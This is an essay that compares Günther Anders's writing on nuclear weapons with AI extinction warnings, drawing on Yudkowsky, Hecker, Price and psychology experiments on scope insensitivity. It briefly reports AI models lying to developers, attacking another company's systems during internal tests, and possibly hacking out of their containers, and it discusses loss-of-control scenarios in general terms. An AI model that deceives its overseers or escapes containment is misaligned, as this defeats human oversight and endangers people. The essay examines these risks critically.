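People have even less to help them picture an AI catastrophe than they had with the bomb. They can associate nuclear war with mushroom clouds and pandemics with morgues, as Mudd points out, but they hear about losing control of a superintelligence in terms of probabilities and alignment failures. Hannah Arendt came closer still to the present case in *The Human Condition* (1958), in a passage that Aphelis prints beside the Commandments. She feared that people might never be able to understand the things they could do, and would then need "artificial machines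 to do our thinking and speaking". However, AI developers face a difficulty that Anders did not emphasise. The bomb's designers could calculate roughly what it would do to a city, even if they could not imagine it, but nobody can yet calculate what a superintelligence would do. This is ordinary ignorance, which research might reduce without enlarging anyone's imagination.

The AI industry has many co-agents. One company makes the chips, another runs the data centre, contractors grade sample answers, and separate teams train, test and sell the model. If the result were a catastrophe, few of them would feel they had caused it. Bellafiore uses Anders's word "mediality" for the way technology and chains of command separate people from their own acts, and he compares the engineer who deploys a dangerous model with both Eichmann and the airman. The comparison with Eichmann fails here, as it did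 with Eatherly, because Eichmann knew what his work was for. Some engineers also discuss the danger in public, so the division of work has not hidden it from them.

The parallel is weakest on Anders's claim that the danger fits no category. AI is hard to classify, because it can be a consumer product, a research project, a weapon or a substitute for employees. Bellafiore worries that people will come to see even the atom bomb as another "normal technology", a phrase that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularized as a description of AI. But they use it to make a claim about how AI will spread and what will limit it, and that claim may be true. Anders treats every classification as an evasion, so his rule cannot be used to tell a mistaken one from a correct one. Under that rule, even the signatories of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* would be evading the danger,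 because they placed AI in a class with pandemics and nuclear war.

AI extinction warnings match Anders's diagnosis most closely when people know about the danger but do not fear it. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 percent. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the expected loss is 830 million lives, more than ten times the number who died in the Second World War. Yet a person can state that percentage in an interview and calmly take the next question. Anders heard the same tone in people who said "I know, I know" about the bomb.

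### The same idea in AI safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who was among the first to argue that AI could kill everyone, also noticed this calm and explained it through experimental psychology. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) collected experiments on scope insensitivity, the finding that concern grows far more slowly than the number of lives at stake. In one, researchers asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per thousand people, a factor of about 600, the average offer only quadrupled, from $3.78 to $15.23.

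He also cites evidence that people judge numbers of deaths on a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase adds the same amount. If *r* is the risk and *w* is what people will pay, then

*w(r) = a + b* log<sub>10</sub> *r*

The two offers put *b* at about $4.11, so multiplying the deaths by ten adds roughly four dollars to the offer. Anders's figures imply that the response stops growing at ten victims, but here it continues to grow, though very slowly. The experiment does not support his stronger claim that feeling vanishes when the number is large enough, since people offered more money to save more lives.

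Yudkowsky did think that something like this vanishing happens with extinction, but he presented this as anecdotal. He wrote that people who would never hurt a child will hear of a danger to everyone and say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He suggested that they put extinction in a "separate magisterium" along with myths and novels, where deaths no longer seem bad. Anders had met the same attitude, and Bellafiore quotes his summary of it: "The bomb is OK because there is no point to us anyway".

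Some psychology research competes with Anders's explanation. In one experiment, smoke came under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it, compared with only 10 percent of those who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. People in an uncertain situation look to see how others are reacting while trying to appear calm themselves, so everybody sees calm faces. This resembles what Anders called the competence-craze, in which each person leaves the worrying to somebody else. But the people in that room could easily imagine a fire. If the public is calm about AI for the same reason they were, imagining the danger more fully will not help much, but seeing a few people react might.

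Yudkowsky and Anders also disagree about the remedy. Anders wanted people to force their feelings to expand. Yudkowsky treats the limit on feeling as a fact about the brain, which cannot produce a thousand times the grief of one funeral. He admits, "I cannot feel our future", and he wants people to reason well about global risks anyway. Anders would have distrusted this advice, because he thought calculation was one way people avoid grasping what they do. Yet someone who follows it can tell a danger to a million people from a danger to everybody, and Anders admits people cannot do this by feeling.

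Yudkowsky does not include Anders in his list of references. This seems typical of the field, since Kim Hecker finds in a Cambridge dissertation that research on existential risk tends to sideline the kind of problem that Heidegger, Arendt and Anders raised. The philosophers who Brewer says are rediscovering Anders are therefore making a connection that most AI safety writers did not start from.

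An idea has more support when two people reach it separately than when one copies the other. Anders and Yudkowsky were not completely separate, however, because Yudkowsky quotes Albert Szent-Györgyi, the discoverer of vitamin C, who said that he was deeply moved by one man's suffering but could talk "impersonally" about a hundred million dead in pulverised cities. Szent-Györgyi's remark expresses the same idea as Anders's and came from the same fear of nuclear war. The experiments are better evidence than their agreement, because the psychologists who ran them were not trying to confirm Anders.

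### Four Commandments applied to AI

None of these writers works through the Commandments with AI in mind. The applications below are new, except where a source is named.

**"It is our business."** Anders argued that nobody should produce the bomb like a refrigerator, without asking the public. Companies produce AI this way, deciding for themselves when to train a more capable model and when it is safe enough to sell. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the human future. Voters cannot remove a chief executive the way they could remove a government that built bombs.

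If the warnings are correct, people who have never used a chatbot run the same risk as subscribers, so a company could not claim everyone's consent by pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who use AI. As Anders put it in a line that Bellafiore quotes, "What has the power to affect everyone is everyone's concern." The commandment's claim that no one is more competent than anyone else is less convincing, since outsiders rely largely on people inside the companies to measure what unreleased models can do and tell them.

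For Anders, an experiment had to stay inside the laboratory. AI companies often defend early release as a way of learning, and OpenAI called the first version of ChatGPT a "research preview". They argue that users find faults that internal tests miss, and that gradual release gives society time to adapt. By Anders's definition, these releases are history and no longer experiments, because they change schools and jobs for people who never agreed to take part. However, a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, while nobody could call back nuclear fallout.

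Keeping a model private does not guarantee that a test stays contained either. Yudkowsky recalls the American Castle Bravo explosion of 1954, which contaminated Aikichi Kuboyama's boat. Its designers expected between four and eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The AI models that attacked another company's systems in 2026 were also undergoing internal tests. Nobody died in the 2026 attack, but in both cases the people in charge were wrong about how far the test's effects would reach.

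**Indestructible blueprints.** Bellafiore extends this commandment to AI when he calls its existence "a brute fact" that nobody can unlearn. The closest thing to a blueprint is a model's weights, a computer file of billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Running a model from its weights requires only suitable computers, whereas building a bomb from its blueprint requires uranium or plutonium and a factory. Once copies of the weights are in circulation, Anders's pessimism about getting rid of a thing is more justified for AI than it was for the bomb.

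Anders's point does not apply in the same way to weights held by only one company, which can delete them. People would still know the training method, but using it again at the same scale would take many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for. Nor does his point apply to a system that nobody has trained. Anders wrote after Hiroshima, when the bomb already existed, whereas the superintelligence in the warnings does not yet exist. Bellafiore therefore gives up too early when he sees little chance of reining in technology and places his hope in moral imagination.

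**The maxims of things.** Anders told officials to examine the motives of their instruments as strictly as their own. He was speaking figuratively about the bomb, but some AI developers now write down principles for their instruments. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In the method its researchers published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and further training rewards the answers that fit those principles better.

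Such principles may well pass Anders's test, since most people could want everyone to be honest and avoid causing harm. But a constitution records only what the developers intended, and the trained system may behave differently. A reader reassured by the document resembles the high official who examines his conscience and finds nothing evil in it. To follow Anders's advice, that reader would have to study how the model behaves, especially in situations its developers did not foresee.

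An essay from Political Theology Network raises a related doubt about whether autonomous weapons programmed with the laws of war would intervene as Hugh Thompson did. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, Thompson, an American pilot, landed his helicopter between the villagers and the soldiers who were killing them.

The companies have a maxim too, since a common defence of building dangerous AI amounts to "I will build it, because otherwise a less careful rival will build it first." If every company adopts this rule, each becomes the rival that the others point to, and together they create the race they use as an excuse. A company that really is more careful than the rest could claim an exception, but its competitors can also claim to be the careful ones.

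### What would count against the view

As with the bomb, a follower of Anders can put calm about AI down to blindness and dismiss alarm as knowledge without feeling. Evidence supports a theory only to the extent that it is likelier if the theory is true than if it is false. Write *B* for the theory that people are blind in Anders's sense and *E* for the observation that they are calm. The odds on *B* after the observation are then

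*P(B | E) / P(not B | E) = [P(E | B) / P(E | not B)] × [P(B) / P(not B)]*

If people would be 90 percent likely to stay calm because of blindness, and 80 percent likely to stay calm because they simply disbelieved the forecasts, then someone who gave blindness a 50 percent chance before seeing the calm should raise that to only about 53 percent.

Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning against this kind of diagnosis. He argues that anyone who accuses an opponent of a psychological error should first show where the opponent has the facts wrong, because no one can work out from psychology how fast AI will improve. Researchers testing Anders's diagnosis would therefore have to exclude people who doubt the forecasts and study those who accept the danger.

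Anders's diagnosis would be doubtful if people usually acted on their estimates of the danger, so that those who moved from 1 percent to 20 percent left their jobs, changed their votes or gave up money roughly in proportion. It would also be doubtful if imagining the deaths didn't change what people did. To test this, researchers could ask half of a group of AI engineers who accept the danger to spend a week trying to picture the deaths in detail, and check that their dread had increased. If a year later no more of them had refused work than in the other half, then salaries, rivalry or a belief that refusing would achieve nothing would better explain why engineers keep working than a lack of imagination would.

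Mudd suspects that the trouble "may not be a lack of imagination" but a clash between two visions, which would complicate any such experiment. The people who want to speed up AI can picture cured diseases, abundance and life beyond Earth in rich detail, and the investor Marc Andreessen considers delay a cause of preventable deaths. The researchers would therefore also have to measure how vividly the engineers imagined success. An engineer who had pictured both outcomes, felt the dread and gone back to work might still be making a terrible mistake, but he would have grasped the deed before accepting or rejecting it, as Anders asked in the Commandments.

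## The views that the comparison fails or counts against the warners

Some critics think the bomb and AI are too different for Anders's diagnosis of one to apply to the other. Others think his ideas do apply to AI, but mainly to the people who warn of extinction. The two views are hard to combine, because someone who warns of a danger that does not exist is mistaken rather than blind in Anders's sense.

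### A tested weapon and a disputed scenario

By the time Anders wrote about the hydrogen bomb, atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and both superpowers had tested thermonuclear devices. Physicists knew how the weapons worked and could rule out one route to extinction. In 1942 Edward Teller, who later championed the hydrogen bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that burning nitrogen would lose energy faster than it produced it and so die out.

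Nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, notes that nuclear weapons are a particular technology, while AI is the general problem of creating intelligence in machines, so the danger was still largely theoretical. Hecker also finds that the argument for the danger switches between two ideas of intelligence. To predict that machines will surpass us, writers compare them with human minds and everything those minds can do. To explain why such machines would be dangerous, the same writers drop that comparison and describe a process that mindlessly picks whichever actions score highest. They still have to show that such a process could acquire all the abilities of a mind. This objection was stronger in 2018 than it is now, because engineers have since built systems that write programs and carry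 out plans without first settling what a mind is.

The linguist Emily Bender doubts that AI is a single thing that can be compared with the bomb. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, whose organisers needed a label for a mixed set of problems. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech or write text. She considers this grouping a marketing device, because it suggests that a single technology can do all these things. She adds that people who speak earnestly of thinking machines benefit from their audience's familiarity with science fiction. Mudd had complained that people have little to help them picture an AI catastrophe. If Bender is right, science fiction has helped them do so since 1920, when Karel Čapek wrote the play that introduced the word "robot" and in which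 robots wipe out humanity.

Her point counts against loose talk about "AI", but not against a warning about one kind of system, such as a general-purpose model that can act on other computers. Similarly, the fact that the word "explosive" also covers dynamite doesn't weaken a warning about hydrogen bombs.

Some critics of the scenarios still expect trouble from AI. Matthew Butterick, an American lawyer and programmer who is suing several AI companies, thinks a failure of alignment is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malignant machine. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, accepts that AI systems may hack their way out of their containers and says this is already happening. But he calls the stories that usually follow, such as a rogue AI designing a supervirus, "primarily a vessel for fear", because they do not help anyone find a realistic policy. Anders wanted people to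 be afraid, but he also wanted their fear to drive them into the streets, so he could have accepted Butterick's test that a warning should help people decide what to do.

The warners reply that they have some evidence, not only stories. Prospect, a British magazine, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying "We're catching our AIs lying", although nobody had instructed the systems to lie or meant to train them to. Evidence of lying is far from evidence that AI could cause extinction, but it matters for the argument because developers rely partly on a system's own reports to know what it is doing.

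### Who has to prove what

Even thin evidence may be enough to justify concern. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued this after the journal *Nature* told its readers in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) proposes that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The two sides therefore have unequal burdens of proof, because everybody may die if the warnings are wrongly dismissed, whereas heeding a false warning wastes some effort.

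His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch. The physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, who put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He treats even this as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk.

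It is not clear how low the bar should go. Suppose people accept the same expected number of deaths *d* from every venture. If a venture puts *L* lives at stake, the highest acceptable chance of disaster is then

*p = d / L*

NASA's target for seven astronauts implies a *d* of 0.00007. For eight billion people, *p* comes to about 1 in 114 trillion, and nobody could show that any new technology is that safe. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary mugger who gets a wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. Price says it doesn't arise here because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer, but it makes his case depend on estimates that the sceptics reject. He shows that *Nature* was wrong to dismiss the danger and that people should investigate it, but not that they should stop building AI.

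His principle is also useful if, as Anders thought, people cannot feel the difference between a large number of deaths and a much larger one. It lowers the threshold as the number rises, so it takes the difference into account without requiring anyone to feel it.

### Firing a weapon and losing control of a system

Somebody has to decide to use a bomb, even in most accidental wars. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm. Anders's advice is meant for people like Petrov, who can still refuse. In the AI scenario, developers lose control of a system they were trying to make useful, and the system does the damage without anyone giving a final order. By that stage there may be no one whose conscience could make a difference.

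The people who could refuse act earlier, when they train a model, connect it to the internet or give it more freedom. Each of these steps looks more innocent than loading a bomb, and nobody who takes one intends to kill anyone. They would fit the description "guiltlessly guilty" better than Eatherly, who knew that his flight was part of an attack. The difference therefore weakens Anders's remedy more than his diagnosis.

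It also makes one of his stranger claims more plausible. Hecker reports that Anders regarded the mere existence of nuclear weapons as a form of action. That is an exaggeration for a warhead in a bunker, which destroys nothing until somebody fires it. But a system that pursues its own aims acts as soon as it is switched on. A government can own a bomb for eighty years without using it in war, which is roughly what Anders hoped for, but it could not run a superintelligence without using it. If such a system were as dangerous as the warners believe, Anders's rule would have to forbid building it as well as using it.

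### Benefits and obstacles

Anders could condemn the hydrogen bomb without depriving patients of treatment, but halting AI might mean giving up benefits in medicine and many other fields. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, start from these benefits. They call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but the drugs must still go through trials that take years. They want to know how to speed up those trials, and they are impatient with people who merely defend existing institutions.

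Narayanan and Kapoor had taken a similar position in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and objected to treating it like a separate species. The 2026 article also questions the assumption, shared by many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, that superintelligence will sweep aside every obstacle in society. It argues that the gap is growing between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In one of its authors' own tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

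This bears on extinction because an AI would have to overcome many obstacles to kill everybody. It would need laboratories or weapons, and it would have to act without enough people noticing in time to stop it. But some obstacles that delay benefits would not prevent a catastrophe. The law requires manufacturers to test new drugs in trials, for example, but a system that had escaped its developers' control would not have to wait for a regulator. Physical obstacles, such as the time it takes to build a factory, would slow it down in either case. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will soon cure every disease than to doubt that it could do enormous harm.

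Kapoor and colleagues favour several lines of defence and call societal resilience the most neglected of them. Greater resilience would help against a cyberattack or an epidemic, and might stop either from growing into something worse. It would not help after extinction, since nobody would be left to recover.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Anders would have liked that explanation, but it does not show that the essay is wrong. The reply still has to make its case on the facts, and it goes on to list what it presents as the essay's most important flaws.

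### Survival as a technical problem

Unlike the critics discussed so far, Hecker thinks Anders's ideas fit AI, and uses them to criticize the research field that produced many of the warnings. Hecker's dissertation interprets work on existential risk using the ideas of Heidegger, Arendt and Anders. Heidegger thought modern technology leads people to see everything, including one another, as stock to be used. Arendt and Anders accepted much of this view, but they also cared whether the human species survived, which Heidegger hardly discussed.

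According to Hecker, researchers on existential risk treat the future as a problem of technical optimisation. They list what could end humanity, estimate how likely each threat is, and look for the most efficient way to reduce the total risk. Since an asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption or the ageing sun will eventually kill a species that stays as it is, they conclude that only more technology, which is itself a source of the danger, can save it.

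The field also treats technology as neutral, so when something goes wrong, it blames the people who use it. Hecker shows how this can lead the field to treat people, who were supposed to be the reason for its work, as the component in need of repair. Some of its writers considered what to do when one individual can acquire the means to kill millions. The astronomer Martin Rees foresaw growing pressure to pick out potential criminals by their genes and physiology before they had done anything. Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu considered drugs and genetic changes that would make people more moral.

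The most ambitious remedy is superintelligence itself. Bostrom argued that a well-designed superintelligence could almost eliminate the risk from asteroids and natural epidemics, and reduce many other risks. In 2008, Yudkowsky described smarter-than-human intelligence as the way out of the period in which humanity is most likely to destroy itself. Anders had said that this period could never end. Hecker compares the hoped-for machine to Atlas, the Titan who held up the sky, because it would relieve people of a responsibility they find too heavy.

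That is a serious criticism of anyone who wants to build a superintelligence in order to be safe. It does not apply to people who want nobody to build one, because they are asking companies to stop, not looking for a technical solution. Anders asked for much the same thing. Such people have become prominent since 2018, and Kapoor and colleagues describe some of the industry's strongest critics as focused on slowing AI down.

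Hecker also concedes that the warners have come close to Anders on one point. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but could use your atoms for something else. Anders had said that the bomb reduces a human being, a loaf of bread and a forest alike to matter that radiation can poison. Hecker objects that the warners fear this indifference only in a future machine, when it is already present in the way people use technology.

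Part of this comparison is out of date. Hecker describes an AI that would begin with meaningless data and have to learn which arrangements of atoms count as people. Current models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can easily tell a person from a stone, though this doesn't show that they would treat the person any better.

### Promethean shame

Anders begins his 1956 book with a visit to an exhibition of machines in California in 1942. The friend with him kept lowering his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that the man was ashamed of how clumsy his hands were beside the perfect machines. He called this feeling Promethean shame and traced it to the fact that people are born rather than made like machines. Nobody chose the design of the human body, it varies from person to person, and engineers can't replace it with a newer model.

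This kind of shame changes the standard by which people judge themselves. They start to see themselves as "faulty constructions" and the machine as faultless until a human being handles it. Anders illustrated this with Icarus, who in Greek myth flew too near the sun on wings his father had made. In Hecker's translation, Anders imagines that the wings would have flown on in triumph if they had been able to "drop Icarus as ballast". He also noticed an odd mixture of pride and humility in this attitude, because people who think so little of themselves are sure they can build something perfect.

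Talk of superior machines need not express this shame. A person can admit that a machine is better at something, as a crane is at lifting, without feeling worth less. Bostrom compares humanity's future with the situation of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on us than on them. This is a comparison of power and does not imply that gorillas or humans deserve to die out. Somebody who warns that superior machines may kill us, and wants to prevent it, evidently thinks human beings are worth keeping.

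The charge is more convincing against some of the field's definitions. Bostrom's standard definition, as Hecker reports, covers anything that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end or permanently ruin its prospects. Intelligent machines built on Earth could fit that description, so if they replaced humanity and flourished, the definition might not count the death of everyone alive today as a catastrophe. Anyone who accepted that outcome because the machines were cleverer or better behaved would be close to wishing that the wings could drop Icarus. The 2023 statement, however, refers simply to extinction, which most readers surely took to mean human extinction.

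Hecker sometimes applies the idea of Promethean shame too widely. In the 1950s and 1960s, many sociologists believed that social institutions lagged behind technology and had to catch up, and Hecker suggests that this belief was also an instance of it. By that standard, Kapoor and colleagues show Promethean shame too, since they want to reform institutions so that society can adapt to AI. The idea would then apply both to the people who expect AI to kill everyone and to their leading critics, so we would learn little about either group from it.

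### Odds of doom

Many warners express their estimate of the danger as a percentage, often called p(doom). Anders distrusted this sort of figure because he feared that people could trade away humanity's survival in a calculation and then stop thinking.

An estimate of probability does not yet do either of these things, since it only says how likely something is. The trouble starts when somebody uses it to justify a bet. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone, *L* the value of what would then be lost, and *B* the value of success. The bet looks worth taking if

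*(1 − p)B > pL*

With *p* at 10 percent, *B* needs to be only a little more than one ninth of *L*. An engineer who expects AI to end disease and poverty may well think it is. The formula doesn't account for everyone else's consent, and Anders would reply that the engineer has no right to risk their lives, however good the odds.

The same percentage can also be a reason to stop. By Price's standard of one accident in ten million flights, a 10 percent chance is a million times too high. Herman Kahn's tables of the nuclear dead could likewise be used to argue for either fallout shelters or limited war. So Anders was right that numbers can ease people's consciences, but whether they do depends on how people use them.

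These estimates are also rough, because there have been no previous superintelligences from which to work out a frequency. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who must choose have to rely on whatever judgements experts can give. But the engineers knew the seals in detail and had seen how the material behaved in the cold, so their judgement rested on more evidence. It would be safer to read "10 percent" as "a danger I take seriously" than as a measurement.

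### Who "we" are

Anders often writes about "the human" as a single figure who has made too much and imagined too little. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, asks what happens to workers and capitalists in this account. Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. He rejected the old Marxist hope that factories would teach workers solidarity, and called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist". He thought workers longed to overcome their own bodies to keep up with the machines.

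Dawsey objects that this explanation treats what may be a problem of capitalism as a problem of machines. It leaves out competition, profit and the ways owners shape technology to suit themselves. He suspects that Anders turned away from class analysis partly because the capitalist countries were enjoying an unexpected boom in the mid-1950s. He also asks who is supposed to resist if all human beings share the same failing.

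Dawsey criticises Anders and mentions AI only briefly, but his objection also applies to some AI extinction warnings. The 2023 statement calls for a "global priority" without naming anyone who should act or stop, although three of its signatories ran companies that could have stopped. Readers could easily conclude that AI is something that happens to humanity rather than something people do.

Extinction would kill owners and workers alike, so the word "we" is accurate for the victims, but it is misleading about who is responsible, because most people in the world have had no say in what the companies build. Anders recognized this when he refused to call nuclear war the suicide of humanity. Later warners, such as Coxon, have also accused companies by name.

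But ownership does not explain everything. The Soviet Union had no capitalists, yet by the 1980s it had a larger stockpile of nuclear warheads than the United States. Anders insisted that human beings' own products threatened them as urgently in the East as in the West, and the history of the arms race supports him on this point.

The people most likely to ask who owns AI have also tended to doubt that it could cause human extinction. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans 2026) argues that the left as a movement has largely refused to take the technology seriously, and has treated it as something to hate, mock and ignore at once. If that is right, the warnings have lacked criticism that could have made them more exact about who is responsible.

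### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Another complaint is that warnings of extinction draw attention away from what AI is already doing. Eisikovits called the fears of 2023 "overblown and misdirected" and said they obscured subtler harms. He argued that people who let algorithms decide whom to hire or who gets a loan will gradually become worse at making such judgements themselves, that recommendation systems leave less to chance, and that students who no longer write essays lose a way of learning to think. He does not mention Anders, but he describes much the same surrender of judgement that Anders feared from his "electronic oracles". So one can share Anders's worry about judgement and still think that talk of extinction distracts from it.

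Others make the complaint for political reasons. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords considered the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee did not rule out a catastrophe. The article itself argues that wealthy groups in the global North promote the idea of existential risk while people elsewhere already suffer harms such as the misinformation campaigns in Kenya.

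In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether the distraction occurs. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

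If the complaint is correct, people who read about extinction should afterwards have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
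| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one of the six results for immediate harm is negative, the fall of 0.42 in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study did not reproduce it. Its figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

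In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes summed up the result online by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, objected to the phrase but pointed out that any bias it revealed would have worked against the finding, which makes the result more credible.

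Participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of immediate risks, which might have interested Anders more than the main result. Taken literally, the ratings mean that participants saw little difference between a catastrophe for the whole species and harms such as bias or job losses. But the ten-point scale may partly explain this, because a person who gives job losses an 8 has only two points left for everything worse.

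The experiments measured what individuals said shortly after reading five short items, so they cannot show the effect of years of such coverage. They also did not measure how parliaments, newspapers and charities divide their time and money. A person can worry about two risks at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for loan decisions. Price thinks regulators should deal with both kinds of risk together, since choices made now will limit later ones, but he admits that money and time are finite. To test the complaint as it applies to institutions, researchers would have to compare hearings, grants and laws from before and after May 2023 and see whether work on present harms shrank or grew along with the rest.

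## Can people grasp the death of everyone?

Anders relied on introspection and newspaper stories when he wrote that nobody can take in the end of humanity. Psychologists and economists have since run relevant experiments, but applying their results requires dividing his diagnosis into claims that an experiment could disprove. He thought that feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of dead. He also thought people miss that killing everyone differs in kind from killing very many. He hoped, but was not sure, that people could train themselves to do better.

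### Two hundred thousand birds

Exxon paid for the best-known experiment on scope insensitivity. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, the company expected officials to claim damages based on contingent valuation, a method in which people are asked what they would pay for something nobody sells, so it hired economists to test the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues surveyed 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta. Participants read that ducks and geese were dying in ponds of waste oil and were asked how much they would pay to have the ponds covered. Each person was given one of three figures for the number of birds the covers would save a year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

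| Birds saved each year | Answers analysed | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The mean offer was 10 percent higher for a hundred times as many birds, and Desvousges and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in nearly all their tests. Exxon stood to gain from the result, but Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the method to pass such a simple test.

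But each participant saw only one of the three numbers. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, pointed out in a 2010 foreword that participants, unlike shoppers, could not compare the options. Somebody who reads only that 20,000 birds die each year can't easily tell whether that is a lot. Other economists objected that the questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent or about 2 percent of the local population, and a reader could reasonably consider all three small. Human extinction does not pose this problem, since everybody knows that no death toll could be larger. The amount a person offers also depends on what they can afford, so it is an imperfect measure of what they feel.

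### One child or millions

The psychologist Paul Slovic studies what he calls psychic numbing, in which large numbers of deaths fail to arouse feeling. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had used the term for the way people in Hiroshima shut off their emotions after the bomb. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an article about genocide, Slovic describes statistics as "human beings with the tears dried off" and argues that they fail to move people to act, however large the numbers.

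Part of his evidence comes from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, by Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997). Participants rated a programme that saved a fixed number of lives more highly when fewer people were in danger, so saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 seemed better than saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The result has proved unreliable. In *Numbing or sensitization*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the studies with five samples totalling 4,799 people. Two samples showed the same preference, but the other three favoured saving the smaller proportion.

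Even the original result only partly supports Anders. If people respond to the proportion of a group at stake, they ought to find extinction very striking, because it kills the whole group.

Slovic also worked on the identifiable-victim effect, the finding that people give more to one particular person than to many anonymous ones. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) approached 121 people sitting alone in a student centre in Pennsylvania and paid each of them $5 for an unrelated survey. Each then read a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. People gave an average of $2.83 when the letter had a photograph and description of one little girl, and $1.17 when it had statistics about starvation in Africa. Yet participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic or touched they felt did not differ significantly between the two letters.

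Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, compared appeals for one sick child and for eight, with and without identifying details such as a picture. They found that the details helped mainly when the appeal was for one child.

Later researchers could not reproduce either result. Maier, Wong and Feldman retested the idea behind the Save the Children experiment and found no effect, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) closely repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans, and FORRT lists that attempt as failed too. The participants were no more willing to contribute for a single identified child than for a single unidentified one.

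Gilad Feldman, who worked on both replications, also cites a 2016 analysis that combined 41 results and found a correlation of 0.05, which explains only 0.25% of the variation in giving. When he and his colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

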